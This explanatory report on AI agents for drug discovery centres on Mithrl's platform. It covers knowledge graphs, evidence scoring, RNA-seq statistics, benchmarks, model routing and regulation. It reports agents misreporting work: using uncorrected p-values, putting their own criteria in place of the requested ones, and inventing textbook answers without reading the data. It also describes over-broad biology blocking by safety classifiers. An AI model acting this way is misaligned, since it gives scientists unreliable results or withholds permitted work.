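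For a joint poster with Mithrl, Elephas measured the concentrations of 46 cytokines, which are proteins, in tumour fragments over time. Mithrl's software then combined these measurements with RNA datasets from patients who had taken checkpoint inhibitors, the class of immunotherapy under study. If the same immune pathway stands out in both, that is better evidence than either alone, but it doesn't show that the RNA change caused the protein change unless both measurements come from the same tumours.

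Some graphs label every edge as laboratory evidence or prediction. *BioTAGME* describes a graph of more than 161,000 nodes and 40 million edges, with one edge type for laboratory evidence and two for predicted links, so a user can exclude the predictions. Without these labels, an AI model that reads the graph could receive predicted links in the same form as measured ones.

Builders also grade the evidence, and the grade should depend on the question, so a single permanent grade for each paper isn't enough. If a company wants to know whether trametinib raises GPNMB on thyroid tumours, the best evidence would be surface protein measured in treated patients' tumours, followed by surface protein in a thyroid cell line, surface protein in melanoma cells, RNA in melanoma cells, and finally a predicted link. If the question were about melanoma, the same records would rank differently.

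### Contradictions and retractions

Sources that seem to disagree often differ only in how much detail they give. Pathway Commons has at least eight versions of the reaction in which MEK acts on ERK, and only some name the exact site on the protein. INDRA links the more specific versions to the more general ones and counts the specific versions as support for the general ones.

OptimusKG allows only one edge between any two entities. When its sources disagree about the relation, a fixed priority list determines the main label. The graph keeps the other versions with their sources and flags possible conflicts. This is a sensible compromise for a large graph, but software that reads only the main label will miss the disagreement. I think a drug company should insist on seeing both sides, because the conflict may be the useful part. For example, if trametinib raised GPNMB in melanoma cells but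 not in thyroid cells, averaging the two results would hide the only one relevant to the program.

Retracted papers have to be removed from the graph. System, a company that builds a graph of statistical associations, says in its updates that it has added the Retraction Watch database, a public record of withdrawn papers. A builder can find retracted papers by checking its graph against such a list. It then has to remove each statement that rests only on retracted papers, recalculate the scores of statements that also have other support, and warn anyone who has already received an answer that used any of these statements. These steps require a system that stores provenance for every statement and answer.

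### Calculating a confidence score

One simple way to calculate a score is Bayes' rule, written with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

A likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of a result if the statement is true, divided by its probability if the statement is false. Suppose a certain kind of study reports an effect 80% of the time when the effect exists and 20% of the time when it doesn't. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 4.

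If one in ten statements of this type is true, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Three independent papers with a likelihood ratio of 4 each multiply the odds by 64. The posterior odds are 64 to 9, a probability of about 88%. If two of the papers use the same dataset, they count as one result, and the posterior odds fall to 16 to 9, or 64%. A company might reasonably start an expensive program at 88% and ask for a repeat experiment at 64%.

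A system can catch this error only if it records which data each paper used. The GPT-4o mini project did so in a second graph, which lists each paper's methods and datasets.

Counting mentions is even worse. INDRA extracted seven mentions of a relation between two proteins, RCHY1 and TP73, from four sentences in two papers. If each mention counted as an independent result with a likelihood ratio of 4, the score would be 99.9%. Counting each paper once instead would give 64%.

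A contradictory result should lower the score. If a fourth independent study of the same kind finds no effect, its likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, and the score drops from 88% back to 64%.

The score also depends on exactly what the statement claims. Suppose RNA rises in 80% of the cases where a protein's activity rises and in 40% of those where it doesn't. Even if the RNA certainly rose, the likelihood ratio for the claim that activity rose is only 2. With the same prior odds, that claim scores 18%. Ten more papers on the RNA wouldn't change the score, because the RNA increase was already certain.

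INDRA's "belief score" instead estimates how likely it is that a program extracted a statement correctly. Bachman and colleagues found that agreement between reading programs helped estimate this, and that most wrong statements came from reading errors rather than bad science. But a program can accurately read a paper that is mistaken, so a buyer should ask Mithrl whether its score measures accurate reading, the strength of the biological evidence, or both.

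Lobentanzer (2026) argues in a set of slides that language models have closed the performance gap and that trust is now the bottleneck. Users need to know why a system retrieved or generated an answer, and they need its confidence to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the statements it scores at 80% are true. Mithrl has not published a comparison of confidence scores with accuracy.

### From the graph back to an answer

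Suppose a scientist asks whether any drug could raise GPNMB on thyroid tumours. Retrieval, the step that picks what the AI model will read, starts by matching "GPNMB" and "thyroid tumours" to their nodes and collecting the edges around them. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru let AI agents do this with ready-made query tools that each accept only certain kinds of input. Many systems also search by meaning, turning the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers and returning the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This can find a paper that name matching missed, but it also returns passages that only sound similar.

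The search may return too much evidence, so the software ranks the results and shows the model only the top few. INDRA, for example, holds 2,494 pieces of evidence for a single relation, the binding of the proteins TP53 and MDM2. Soman, Rose and colleagues used a graph this way to build prompts in *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models* (2023).

The ranking rule has a large effect on the answer. If it favours frequently mentioned relations, it will keep returning well-known ones. Ranking by similarity to the question "what raises GPNMB?" will tend to return papers in which something raised it. A better rule would account for tissue, assay and grade, show each dataset once, and reserve a few places for opposite results.

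If nobody has tested trametinib in thyroid cells, the melanoma record will probably be near the top of the search results. The model receives the record and the original sentence, and should answer that trametinib raised GPNMB's RNA threefold in one melanoma line, and that the retrieved evidence includes no test in thyroid cells and no measurement of surface protein. A poor answer would be that trametinib upregulates GPNMB and could therefore make thyroid tumours easier to treat. Both answers can cite the same paper, so a citation alone doesn't show that an answer is sound.

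A second model can compare each sentence of the answer with the passage it cites. *Biomedical Hypothesis Explainability with Graph-Based Context Retrieval* goes further, with a loop that finds flawed parts of an explanation and revises both the chain of evidence and the selection of supporting papers. Such a loop could keep swapping papers until they all agree with the hypothesis, so it should also have to search for opposing results.

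Adarsh also promises customers "complete chain-of-thought reasoning", meaning the text that a model writes before answering. This can help a scientist find a bad step, but it doesn't replace a record of where each finding came from, because a model can write a fluent argument from a finding that no paper contains.

### Common failures and how to spot them

Even a perfectly extracted graph inherits the biases of its source papers. Scientists study some genes far more than others. In INDRA, 63% of statements rest on a single sentence or database entry, while 82 statements have more than 1,000 mentions each. A heavily studied gene therefore has more edges, higher scores and a better chance of retrieval, whether or not it is important in the disease at hand. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025) also warns that a graph may repeat findings that hold only in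 the population the original researchers studied.

Scientists also publish positive results more readily than negative ones. If 20 laboratories test a relation that doesn't exist, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, on average one will appear to find it. If only that laboratory publishes, the graph will contain one paper supporting the relation and none contradicting it.

| Failure | What the user sees | Quick check |
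|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous name | A cited paper is about a different gene, or not about a gene at all | Open ten sources for a short symbol such as ER |
| Lost context | A result from mice or melanoma cells appears as a general fact | Ask for the species, tissue, dose and assay behind each claim |
| Double counting | The score jumps when someone adds a review or a reanalysis | Group the sources by dataset and recalculate |
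| Bias towards much-studied genes | The same few genes lead every list | Enter a random list of genes and see whether they still lead |
| Missing negative results | Nearly every idea looks promising | Ask about a target that failed in the company's own laboratory |

A drug company can fix part of the last problem itself. It probably has years of unpublished failed experiments, which could be the most valuable data it adds to a system like Mithrl's. The records of these failures are likely to be messier than those of the successes, with missing doses and unexplained sample names, so somebody will have to clean them up first.

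## Analysing raw experimental data with AI agents

A drug company's own experiments produce raw data files, which someone has to analyse before they can be used as evidence. Since 2024, Mithrl has sold software that does this analysis in response to a question typed in ordinary language.

Mithrl's customer case study *From Data Overload to Decision Advantage* (2026) describes three parts of the system. Data intake converts files from different instruments into a common format. Computational workflows analyse them with "validated methods". Knowledge bases then connect the results to published research and to what the customer already knows. Mithrl checks each part against a schema, a fixed description of what the data should look like. A schema check can catch a missing column, but it can't show that the agent chose the right statistical test, and Mithrl hasn't published which methods it validated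 or how.

The usual steps for RNA sequencing are public, however, and any such system has to get through them.

### From raw reads to gene counts

Suppose the company wants to know whether trametinib raises GPNMB in thyroid cancer cells. It grows one thyroid cancer cell line in eight dishes, treats four with the drug and four with only the solvent, and sequences the RNA after 24 hours. Each dish yields perhaps 25 million reads.

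The sequencing machine gives every letter in a read a quality score, Q = −10 log₁₀(P), where P is the probability that the letter is wrong. A score of 30 means a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. An agent can trim the low-quality ends off the reads or leave them on. Light trimming removes leftover laboratory sequences, but heavy trimming discards usable data.

What the agent does when a whole dish looks poor matters more. One bad dish among four can hide a real effect, which is a reason to drop it. But an agent that drops dishes after seeing the results can produce almost any result, so the company should set the rule for excluding them beforehand.

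This is also the time to look for swapped labels. Trametinib normally lowers the activity of the gene DUSP6, so a "treated" dish with high DUSP6 activity probably never got the drug. In the Mendelspod podcast episode *How AI Is Doing Science with Vivek Adarsh, CEO of Mithrl*, Adarsh described a customer who avoided a costly error because Mithrl's software caught a wrongly labelled sample.

Next the agent matches reads to genes. A program such as STAR places each read on the full genome. Salmon compares reads only with known RNA sequences, which is much faster and usually good enough for counting. Using the full genome is worth the extra computing time if the company also wants to find unknown forms of a gene.

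Either program needs a reference, and an agent can easily pick the wrong one. Matching human reads to the mouse genome is an obvious error because the share of reads that match drops sharply. An outdated version of the human genome is harder to spot because most reads still match, even though the positions of many genes have shifted. The safest choice is normally the version the company used for its earlier experiments, unless it reprocesses those too.

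### Making the dishes comparable

The counts now need a common scale, since a dish with twice as many reads will show about twice the count for every gene. The simplest correction is to divide each count by the dish's total number of reads, but this can mislead. If one gene becomes so active under the drug that it takes up half of all the reads, every other gene gets about half its usual share and appears less active, even though its activity hasn't changed.

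DESeq2, a widely used statistics package, avoids this by dividing each gene's count in a dish by that gene's average across all the dishes, then using the median of those ratios to rescale the dish. The method assumes that most genes did not change. If a drug shuts down gene activity across the whole cell, that assumption is false and the rescaling will hide the drop. Adding a known amount of foreign RNA to each dish before sequencing would reveal it, but an agent can't do this once the data has been collected.

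Rescaling doesn't remove batch effects, which are differences in readings caused by the day, the technician or the chemicals. Say the laboratory processes three treated dishes and one untreated dish on Monday, then one treated and three untreated on Tuesday. Monday's chemicals raise the reading for one gene by 1.0 on a base-2 log scale. The treated dishes then average 0.75 above the Tuesday level and the untreated ones 0.25, so the drug seems to raise the gene's reading by 0.5, or 41%, even though it had no effect.

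The usual sign is that samples cluster by date when the software plots them by overall similarity. An agent can put the day into the statistical model:

log activity = baseline + drug effect + day effect

The agent could also subtract the day effect first and analyse what remains. This gives cleaner plots, but a later test won't account for the adjustment, so its results will look more certain than they are. If the laboratory processed all the treated dishes on Monday and all the others on Tuesday, neither method works, and the agent should tell the scientist to repeat the experiment.

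### Comparing 20,000 genes at once

For each gene, the agent now tests whether the treated and untreated dishes differ by more than chance would explain. The result is a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect on the gene.

With four dishes in each group, the choice of test has a large effect. A rank test, which uses only the order of the measurements, makes few assumptions and is little affected by outliers. But there are only 70 ways to divide eight dishes into two groups of four, so its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, and no gene could remain significant after correction for 20,000 tests. DESeq2 assumes a particular pattern of random variation and pools information across genes to estimate it, which lets it detect real changes in small experiments. With dozens of patients in each group, the rank test becomes a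 reasonable choice.

The correction is necessary because there are so many genes. If none of 20,000 genes changed, about 5% of them, or 1,000, would have p-values below 0.05. If 1,000 genes really changed and the test detected 800 of them, the other 19,000 would add about 950 false findings, so more than half of the genes identified would be wrong.

The most common remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings in the list. The software sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with

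(k / m) × 0.05

where m is the number of tests. It finds the highest rank that passes and keeps everything up to that rank. With only five genes, it works like this:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Below plain 0.05? | Kept after correction? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 | Yes | No |
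| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | No | No |

The plain threshold keeps four genes and the procedure keeps three. If the fourth p-value had been 0.039, the procedure would have kept four, even with the third p-value above its own limit.

The stricter Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Here it would keep only the two genes with p-values below 0.01, and with 20,000 genes it would require a p-value below 0.0000025. Bonferroni makes sense when one false lead would be very expensive. A company that plans to retest its 50 best genes can tolerate a few false ones and will find more real ones with Benjamini-Hochberg.

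*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026), a test of 12 models on data from published studies, describes a group of failures in which agents used uncorrected p-values or too permissive a test and reported several times too many genes. An unusually long gene list is therefore a reason to check which column of p-values the agent used.

### Why a thousand cells can be one sample

In single-cell experiments, an agent can also easily make the mistake of treating cells as independent samples. Suppose a laboratory gives a drug to three mice, leaves three untreated and sequences 1,000 cells from each. An agent that compares the 3,000 treated cells with the 3,000 untreated ones will get very small p-values, but only three mice received the drug, and cells from the same mouse resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the drug.

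The size of the error depends on how alike they are. If a share ρ of the variation in a gene is due to differences between animals, then n cells per animal inflate the variance of the average by

1 + (n − 1) × ρ

compared with n independent cells. With 1,000 cells and ρ = 0.1, the factor is about 101. The 3,000 treated cells carry as much information as about 30 independent ones, and the standard error is ten times larger than the agent thinks. A difference of half a standard error, which is nothing at all (p = 0.62), looks like five standard errors, with a p-value below one in a million. Benjamini-Hochberg offers no protection, since it takes the p-values as given.

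A reader can often recognise the problem from thousands of "significant" genes with tiny changes, or from a sample size equal to the number of cells. The simplest fix is to add up each gene's counts within each animal, then compare the three totals from one group with the three from the other. Models that include both cells and animals can use more of the data, but they are slower and easier to set up incorrectly.

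### From a gene list to an interpretation

A list of 400 changed genes is hard to interpret, so the agent looks for pathways, which are groups of genes that work together. One method counts how many of a pathway's genes are on the list. If the company measured 20,000 genes and 400 changed, a pathway of 100 genes would have, on average, 400 × 100 / 20,000 = 2 on the list by chance, so finding eight suggests that more than chance is involved.

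But perhaps only 10,000 genes are active enough in thyroid cells for the experiment to detect a change, including all 100 in the pathway. The expected overlap is then four, and eight is only twice that. Agents that use the whole genome as the background will find pathways whose genes are active in the tissue anyway, rather than pathways affected by the experiment.

A different method ranks every gene by its change in expression and tests whether the pathway's genes cluster near the top or bottom of the ranking. It needs no cut-off and can detect many small shifts in the same direction. Counting overlaps is easier to explain and works when the scientist has only a list of genes.

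Finally, the agent compares the result with the literature and the customer's earlier findings. For trametinib, it might report that GPNMB's RNA rose in the thyroid line, as it had in melanoma cells, and suggest measuring the protein on the cell surface.

A language model's knowledge can contaminate the analysis here. Shaked and Nagisetty found agents that added well-known marker genes from memory, tested only candidates they had thought of themselves, or wrote a textbook answer without opening the data. A customer can check for this by replacing the gene names with codes, rerunning the analysis and translating the codes back. The statistical results should be identical. The customer can also mix the labels, so that each "group" contains two treated and two untreated dishes, and see whether the agent still finds an exciting result.

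### Getting the same result three years later

In Mithrl's *Webinar* (2026), Adarsh argued that if another scientist repeats an analysis three years later and gets a different result, the software is "just a fancy AI tool". Drug companies need repeat analyses to give the same result because an early experiment may end up in a regulatory filing or patent dispute long after the people who ran it have left.

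Repeating an analysis can mean rerunning the saved code or asking the agent the question again. Rerunning the code is much easier to control. The company has to keep the code, the exact version of every package, the reference genome, the release of the pathway database, the thresholds and any random seed. A container, which is a sealed copy of the software environment, holds most of these. A digital fingerprint of each input file shows whether the file has changed, and a log records who or what made each choice. A scientist in 2029 can then rerun the 2026 analysis without calling a language model.

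AI agents can reach different conclusions when they analyse the same data more than once. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) repeatedly asked agents whether the same financial data contained a predictable pattern. For the three strongest models, two runs disagreed 12%, 15% and 20% of the time, though the rates may differ in biology. *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (2025) found that older models were more consistent, with most results varying by no more than 10% over three runs.

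Agreement between runs doesn't make the answer correct, though. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), each of three language models selected the same list of changed genes every time it ran. At one threshold, Gemini's list matched the DESeq2 result completely on the paper's overlap measure, while Claude's had no genes in common with it.

Mithrl's standard is "Same inputs, same outputs", every time, which it can meet for a saved workflow. For a repeated question, the software would have to match it to the earlier one and reuse that workflow, because the underlying model may have changed or become unavailable since. To test how fragile a new result is, a customer should instead have the agent start afresh several times. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends many runs and models from at least two providers. If the conclusion changes, comparing the saved code will show which decision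 changed it.

### How well agents do on independent tests

Researchers have built several benchmarks for this kind of work, and agents have improved quickly on all those with results over time. *Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark in which agents answer questions about real biological datasets. The best accuracy in the original BixBench paper was about 21%, according to Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology*. Phylo's own agent reached 52.2% in February 2026.

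Flawed questions probably caused some of the remaining failures. *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* reports that an agent using GPT-5.5 answered 49 of 50 questions correctly on a curated version of the benchmark. The agent also did the calculation for the remaining question correctly, but the reference answer used the opposite sign convention for a score. Scores on BixBench-Verified-50 therefore no longer distinguish good agents from very good ones.

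BioMysteryBench tests whether agents can work out facts that are already known, such as which gene a laboratory switched off or which virus a patient had, which avoids disputes over method. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions, including 23 that nobody on a panel of human experts solved. Claude Opus 4.6 was more consistent on the others. When it solved one of those, it usually did so in at least four of five attempts, whereas nearly half of the hard questions it solved were ones it got right only once or twice in five attempts.

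The testing company Vals AI now runs the benchmark independently, and its *BioMysteryBench* (2026) ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, with 81% in November. Judging by the counts of wrong answers, each model made 270 attempts, so only five answers separate first and third place. The great majority of wrong answers were confident, which is a problem for a biologist who relies on the agent's tone to decide what to check.

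Longer tasks are harder for agents. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent the raw data from a published study and the methods to use. The agent must reproduce the study's outputs, such as gene counts and tables of changed genes, closely enough to preserve their biological meaning. The models in the original test averaged 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 gigabytes of data and 0.10 on those with more than 100.

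OmicsBench instead sets a chain of subtasks, so an early mistake can affect later answers. Every model scored lower after its first step. Most of the common failures came from agents submitting too much or replacing the requested criterion with their own.

*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) comes closest to testing the judgement a good analyst needs. It gave agents 129 simulated problems with flawed data, a quantity to estimate and little further guidance. Agents often noticed a warning sign but failed to act on it. In the trametinib experiment, an agent making this mistake would notice that the dishes cluster by date but still run the comparison without the day in the model. The problems come from OpenAI, whose models also lead the results, although outside experts reviewed 82 of the problems. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra has since raised the score from 28.7% to 37.8%, according to the software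 company Vellum.

| Benchmark | The agent's task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---:|---|
| BixBench-Verified-50 | Answer short questions about a dataset | 98% | GPT-5.5 |
| BioMysteryBench | Recover a hidden fact from the data | 81% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| OmicsBench, without feedback | Carry out a chain of dependent steps | 0.57 | Claude Opus 5 |
| BixBench3 | Rebuild a published analysis from raw data | 0.52 | Gemini 4 Argon |
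| GeneBench-Pro | Choose and carry out the right analysis | 37.8% | GPT-6 Astra |

The BixBench3 figure comes from Edison Scientific's current leaderboard, *BixBench3* (2026). GPT-6 Sol scores 0.47 there and costs $13 a task, compared with $59 for the leader, so a company with many routine analyses might prefer the cheaper model. The scores don't measure the same thing, and a low score can make an agent look worse than it is. On BixBench3, an agent loses marks when its output differs from a published table, even if the original researchers made the mistake.

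They also lag behind the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, isn't in the table, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that it scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a broader test of scientific work, compared with 52.6% for its predecessor.

Mithrl does not appear on the Vals AI or Edison lists, which rank models rather than finished products. Its fixed workflows could well do better than a model working alone, because an agent that has to call an approved DESeq2 workflow can't skip correcting the p-values. But an unusual experiment may not fit any approved workflow, and the agent would then have to choose the analysis method itself.

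### The gene-therapy company and Elephas

Mithrl's clearest customer case study is about an unnamed, publicly traded gene-therapy company. The company uses adeno-associated viruses to put therapeutic genes into cells, and single-cell and single-nucleus RNA sequencing to see where the added gene is active and whether the treatment is safe. According to the case study, analyses that had taken 8 to 10 weeks took less than a week with Mithrl's software, and biologists who couldn't program could run them.

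The saving is plausible because the standard human genome doesn't contain the therapy's modified gene, so an analyst has to build a custom reference before the software can count that gene's RNA reliably. Mithrl says this used to be slow and that its system does it almost immediately.

The case study doesn't break down the 8 to 10 weeks. If most of that time was spent waiting for a busy bioinformatician, any tool that biologists can use themselves would have removed much of it. Mithrl also doesn't say how many analyses the case study covers or compare the new results with the old ones. Since the data come from many cells in what may be a few animals, a prospective customer should ask whether the workflow treats each cell or each animal as an independent sample.

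*Rapid and autonomous multi-agent augmented analysis of immune checkpoint inhibitor responses* (Shaw, Vivelo and colleagues, 2026), a joint poster with Elephas, describes tests on 131 human tumour specimens. Elephas gave each tumour fragment a control antibody and then a checkpoint inhibitor in the same well, so each fragment served as its own comparison. About 24% of the specimens (roughly 31) responded, and these fell into four groups according to which cytokines rose.

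Mithrl's agents then compared these groups with the public RNA data from treated patients. They matched the responding specimens to tumour types that earlier research had linked to a good response, and found many of Elephas's cytokines in immune pathways that were more active in patients who did well. Some of the nine cytokines that best predicted a response changed in the same direction in the patients' RNA, but others did not. Shaw and colleagues suggest that a single RNA measurement misses changes over time. This is possible, but almost any disagreement between the datasets could be explained the same way.

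Their conclusion that the public data validated the four groups is too strong. With about 31 responding specimens, the groups average fewer than eight members each, and the poster doesn't report whether the people who provided the tumours ever took the drugs or improved. The pathway result also has the background problem described above. All 46 proteins on the panel are immune signals or close relatives, so some were bound to turn up in immune pathways. A better test would be whether the nine predictive cytokines match the patients' RNA more closely than nine others drawn at random from the same panel.

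## Connecting the system to a drug company's data and choosing the models it runs on

Mithrl-1 runs inside each customer's own computing environment, so someone has to connect it to the systems that hold the customer's data. A job advert on Hirebase that predates Mithrl-1 was for "Forward Deployed Engineers" to fit the platform into customers' private clouds, which are parts of a cloud provider's network reserved for one company. Drugmakers differ in their data, laboratory tests, rules and preferred models, according to a trade report that Simplify reprints, so one standard installation wouldn't suit them all. Customers can later build more agents themselves.

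Mithrl's software and the customer's files stay in that environment, but the frontier models usually run elsewhere. Claude, for example, runs on servers belonging to Anthropic or a large cloud provider, so every request sends some of the customer's information outside. A question about whether trametinib raises GPNMB in thyroid cancer reveals the drug, the target and the disease. A company that can't accept this could run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, though that model is usually weaker.

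### How a router divides the work

Mithrl-1 uses model routing, which means sending each request to one of several AI models according to its content, difficulty or cost. Mithrl hasn't published its routing rules, but most routers work in roughly the same way.

A scientist might ask which approved drugs could raise GPNMB on thyroid tumours, and whether any would be too toxic to combine with CAR T cells. The software splits the question into steps. Matching names to standard identifiers takes a lookup table or a small model. Reading 40 papers for doses and cell types takes a mid-priced model, and reanalysing the company's own sequencing data takes a saved workflow. Weighing conflicting results probably takes a frontier model.

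For each step, the router rules out models that the customer's contracts or data policy forbid. It then picks the cheapest remaining model that has done well enough on similar steps in past tests. It sends the request, checks the answer, tries a stronger model if the check fails, and records which model replied. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) describes splitting work this way across three tiers of model, one of them running on a desktop machine.

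The check matters a great deal. Say a frontier model costs $1.92 a question and a small one costs $0.10. The small model answers 80% of questions correctly, and the check catches three-quarters of its mistakes. The router then passes 15% of questions on to the frontier model, and the average cost is

$0.10 + 0.15 × $1.92 = $0.39

That is about a fifth of the cost of using the frontier model every time. But the other 5% of answers are wrong and the check missed them, so a company asking 10,000 questions a month would receive 500 wrong answers. A buyer should ask how the check works before considering the savings from routing.

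### What each model reads

A model's context is everything it receives before replying: the question, standing instructions, descriptions of its tools, retrieved evidence and the drug program's history. The software should first remove anything the user has no right to see, then keep what the current step needs. The history is easy to overlook, but if the company decided last year that only protein measured on the cell surface counts as proof, a model without that decision in its context may accept an RNA result instead.

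Mane explains that agents use a lot of context because each step resends the instructions and all earlier results. In usage data from Vantage, which tracks cloud spending, input accounted for about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session.

Models charge by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, with 5,500 tokens of instructions, and each step adds 3,000 tokens of results. The first step reads 5,500 tokens and the tenth reads 32,500. The total input is

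10 × 5,500 + 3,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 190,000 tokens

If the agent also writes 10,000 tokens, the question uses 200,000.

A common way to cut this is to keep the latest result in full and replace each earlier one with a 300-token summary. This lowers the total by 47%, to 105,200 tokens, including those used to write the summaries. A summary may leave out a detail that matters later, for example that the cells came from a melanoma, so each one should link to the full record.

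### What 45% fewer tokens is worth

Mithrl reports that its platform needed 45% fewer tokens than "standard workflows" in a benchmark that used the same frontier models for both. The company hasn't said what those workflows were. If they resent everything to the model at each step, sending ordinary summaries instead could account for the whole saving.

A company that asks 10,000 questions a month, at 200,000 tokens each, uses 2 billion tokens a month. At a flat price of $5 per million tokens, that costs $10,000, or $5,500 after Mithrl's saving.

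Actual prices depend on the type of token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cache reads, which reuse text the provider has kept from an earlier request. A cache helps only when the new request begins with exactly the same text as the earlier one. The table gives the monthly cost of the 10,000 questions, excluding any fee for storing text in the cache.

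| Method | Tokens per question | Flat $5 per million | Fable 5.2, no cache | Fable 5.2, with cache |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Send everything again | 200,000 | $10,000 | $19,200 | $6,915 |
| Cut every type of token by 45% | 110,000 | $5,500 | $10,560 | $3,803 |
| Summarise earlier results | 105,200 | $5,260 | $12,384 | $7,868 |

With caching on, summaries use 47% fewer tokens but cost 14% more. They remove repeated text, which caching already makes almost free, and add newly written text, which is the most expensive kind. A buyer should therefore ask Mithrl for the bill with caching on, since fewer tokens don't always mean a lower bill.

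Even the largest saving in the table, $8,640 a month, is less than half the $20,833 a month that a chemist costs at Ganesh's figure of $250,000 a year. If a smaller context made each of 10,000 answers take a minute longer to check, the extra 167 hours would be roughly one full-time job and would cost the company more than it pays for Fable in any of these cases. Long analyses of raw data, like those on BixBench3, cost far more each, so a company that ran thousands of them would have more reason to reduce token use.

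### Installing it, one source at a time

Mithrl hasn't published an installation guide, but any project to connect such a system to a company's data has to start with a list of data sources. Electronic lab notebooks hold what scientists did and why, sample-tracking systems record which tube is which, and data stores hold the large files from instruments. For each source, the list should give the owner, the format, how often the data change, and whether contracts and patients' consent allow this use. Starting with a single drug program is sensible.

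The engineers then map the formats to each other. A dish may be labeled "TPC-1 + tram, 10 nM" in a notebook and listed as sample 0412 in the tracking system, while the data store has two files with 0412 in their names. Another scientist may have written the same dose as 6.2 ng/mL, and software that reads this as 6.2 nM will show a false difference between two identical experiments. A scientist should check a random sample of the mappings, because a wrong one looks normal on the screen.

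If the software reads every source through one account with broad access, its answers can reveal data that the scientist asking isn't allowed to open. The search should use that scientist's access rights and apply them before a model reads anything. A summary of a restricted experiment needs the same restriction as the experiment. USDM, a life-sciences consultancy, argues that every connector between an AI model and a company's data needs an owner, access review, testing, monitoring and change control.

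Mithrl also has to keep its customers' data apart, with a separate cloud account and separate encryption keys for each. Every installation can receive public evidence, but nothing private should leave it. This could conflict with Mithrl's commercial interests, since the trade report on Simplify argues that Mithrl becomes more valuable if each customer's differences strengthen the shared infrastructure. Reusing a file converter is harmless, but a rival who saw ten questions about GPNMB would know what the company is working on. The contract should state what Mithrl's engineers may take with them and whether they may also work for a direct competitor.

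For each answer, the log should store the user, the time, the question, the versions of the records retrieved, the exact model, the tools it called and any approval. The log needs as much protection as the data, since it contains the company's unpublished ideas.

Finally, the engineers hand the system over to the scientists, preferably starting with a small group working on questions the customer has already answered. Someone on the customer's staff takes charge of each connection, and the engineers give up their access. Six months later, the customer should be able to add a new type of experiment without a visit from Mithrl.

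### Which regulations apply, and from what stage

The main American rule on electronic records is 21 CFR Part 11. It applies to electronic records that other Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations require and to those that a company submits to the agency. It requires validated systems, limited access and a time-stamped audit trail in which a correction doesn't hide the earlier entry. Part 11 normally doesn't cover an exploratory study of GPNMB in thyroid cells, but it does cover the electronic records that the company submits in its IND.

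| Stage | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Target choice and exploratory research | No general FDA record-keeping rule | No general medicines rule on records |
| Safety studies before human trials | Good laboratory practice (21 CFR Part 58) and Part 11 | Good laboratory practice directives |
| Clinical trials | Investigational-drug rules (Part 312) and Part 11 | Clinical Trials Regulation and good clinical practice |
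| Commercial manufacturing | Good manufacturing practice (Parts 210 and 211) and Part 11 | Good manufacturing practice, including Annex 11 on computer systems |

Regulators treat AI in much the same way. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI that produces information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used in drug discovery. The FDA asks a company to define the question and the model's role, then test the model more strictly the more influence it has and the more harm a wrong decision would do. In its 2024 reflection paper, the European Medicines Agency considers the use of AI in discovery low-risk from a regulatory perspective, because a poor model mainly hurts the company using it. If the results become part of the evidence for a medicine, the agency expects the company to follow the standards for non-clinical development.

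The EU's AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The exemption probably covers choosing a drug target, but a company that later used the same software to select trial patients couldn't assume it still applied. European privacy law applies to identifiable patient data at every stage.

IntuitionLabs' *Evaluating AI Vendors for Life Sciences Compliance* recommends asking suppliers about Part 11, Annex 11, GAMP 5 (an industry guide to validating computer systems) and ICH Q9 (an international guideline on managing quality risks). A company needn't validate everything in its first month, but it should switch on the audit trail on the first day, because nobody can reconstruct it three years later.

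### Biology safeguards and vetted access

The strongest models don't answer every biology question. Anthropic checks requests to its Claude Fable models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous content, and passes flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5, an older and less capable model. Software that calls Fable directly, as Mithrl's could, has to configure this fallback itself or handle refusals.

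Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology blocked, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes the backlash from researchers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about toxicology, virology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable wasn't yet usable for drug development. Useful and harmful work can be hard to tell apart in this field. For example, the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Fable 5.2 still reroutes many biology questions.

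The rerouting can distort a comparison. Suppose the company asks Fable to rank 50 compounds for use with CAR T cells, one request per compound, and the classifier flags 12 of them because papers about them discuss poisoning. Opus 5 scores those 12 and Fable scores the other 38, so part of the difference in rank comes from the models. The company should rerun all 50 on a single model.

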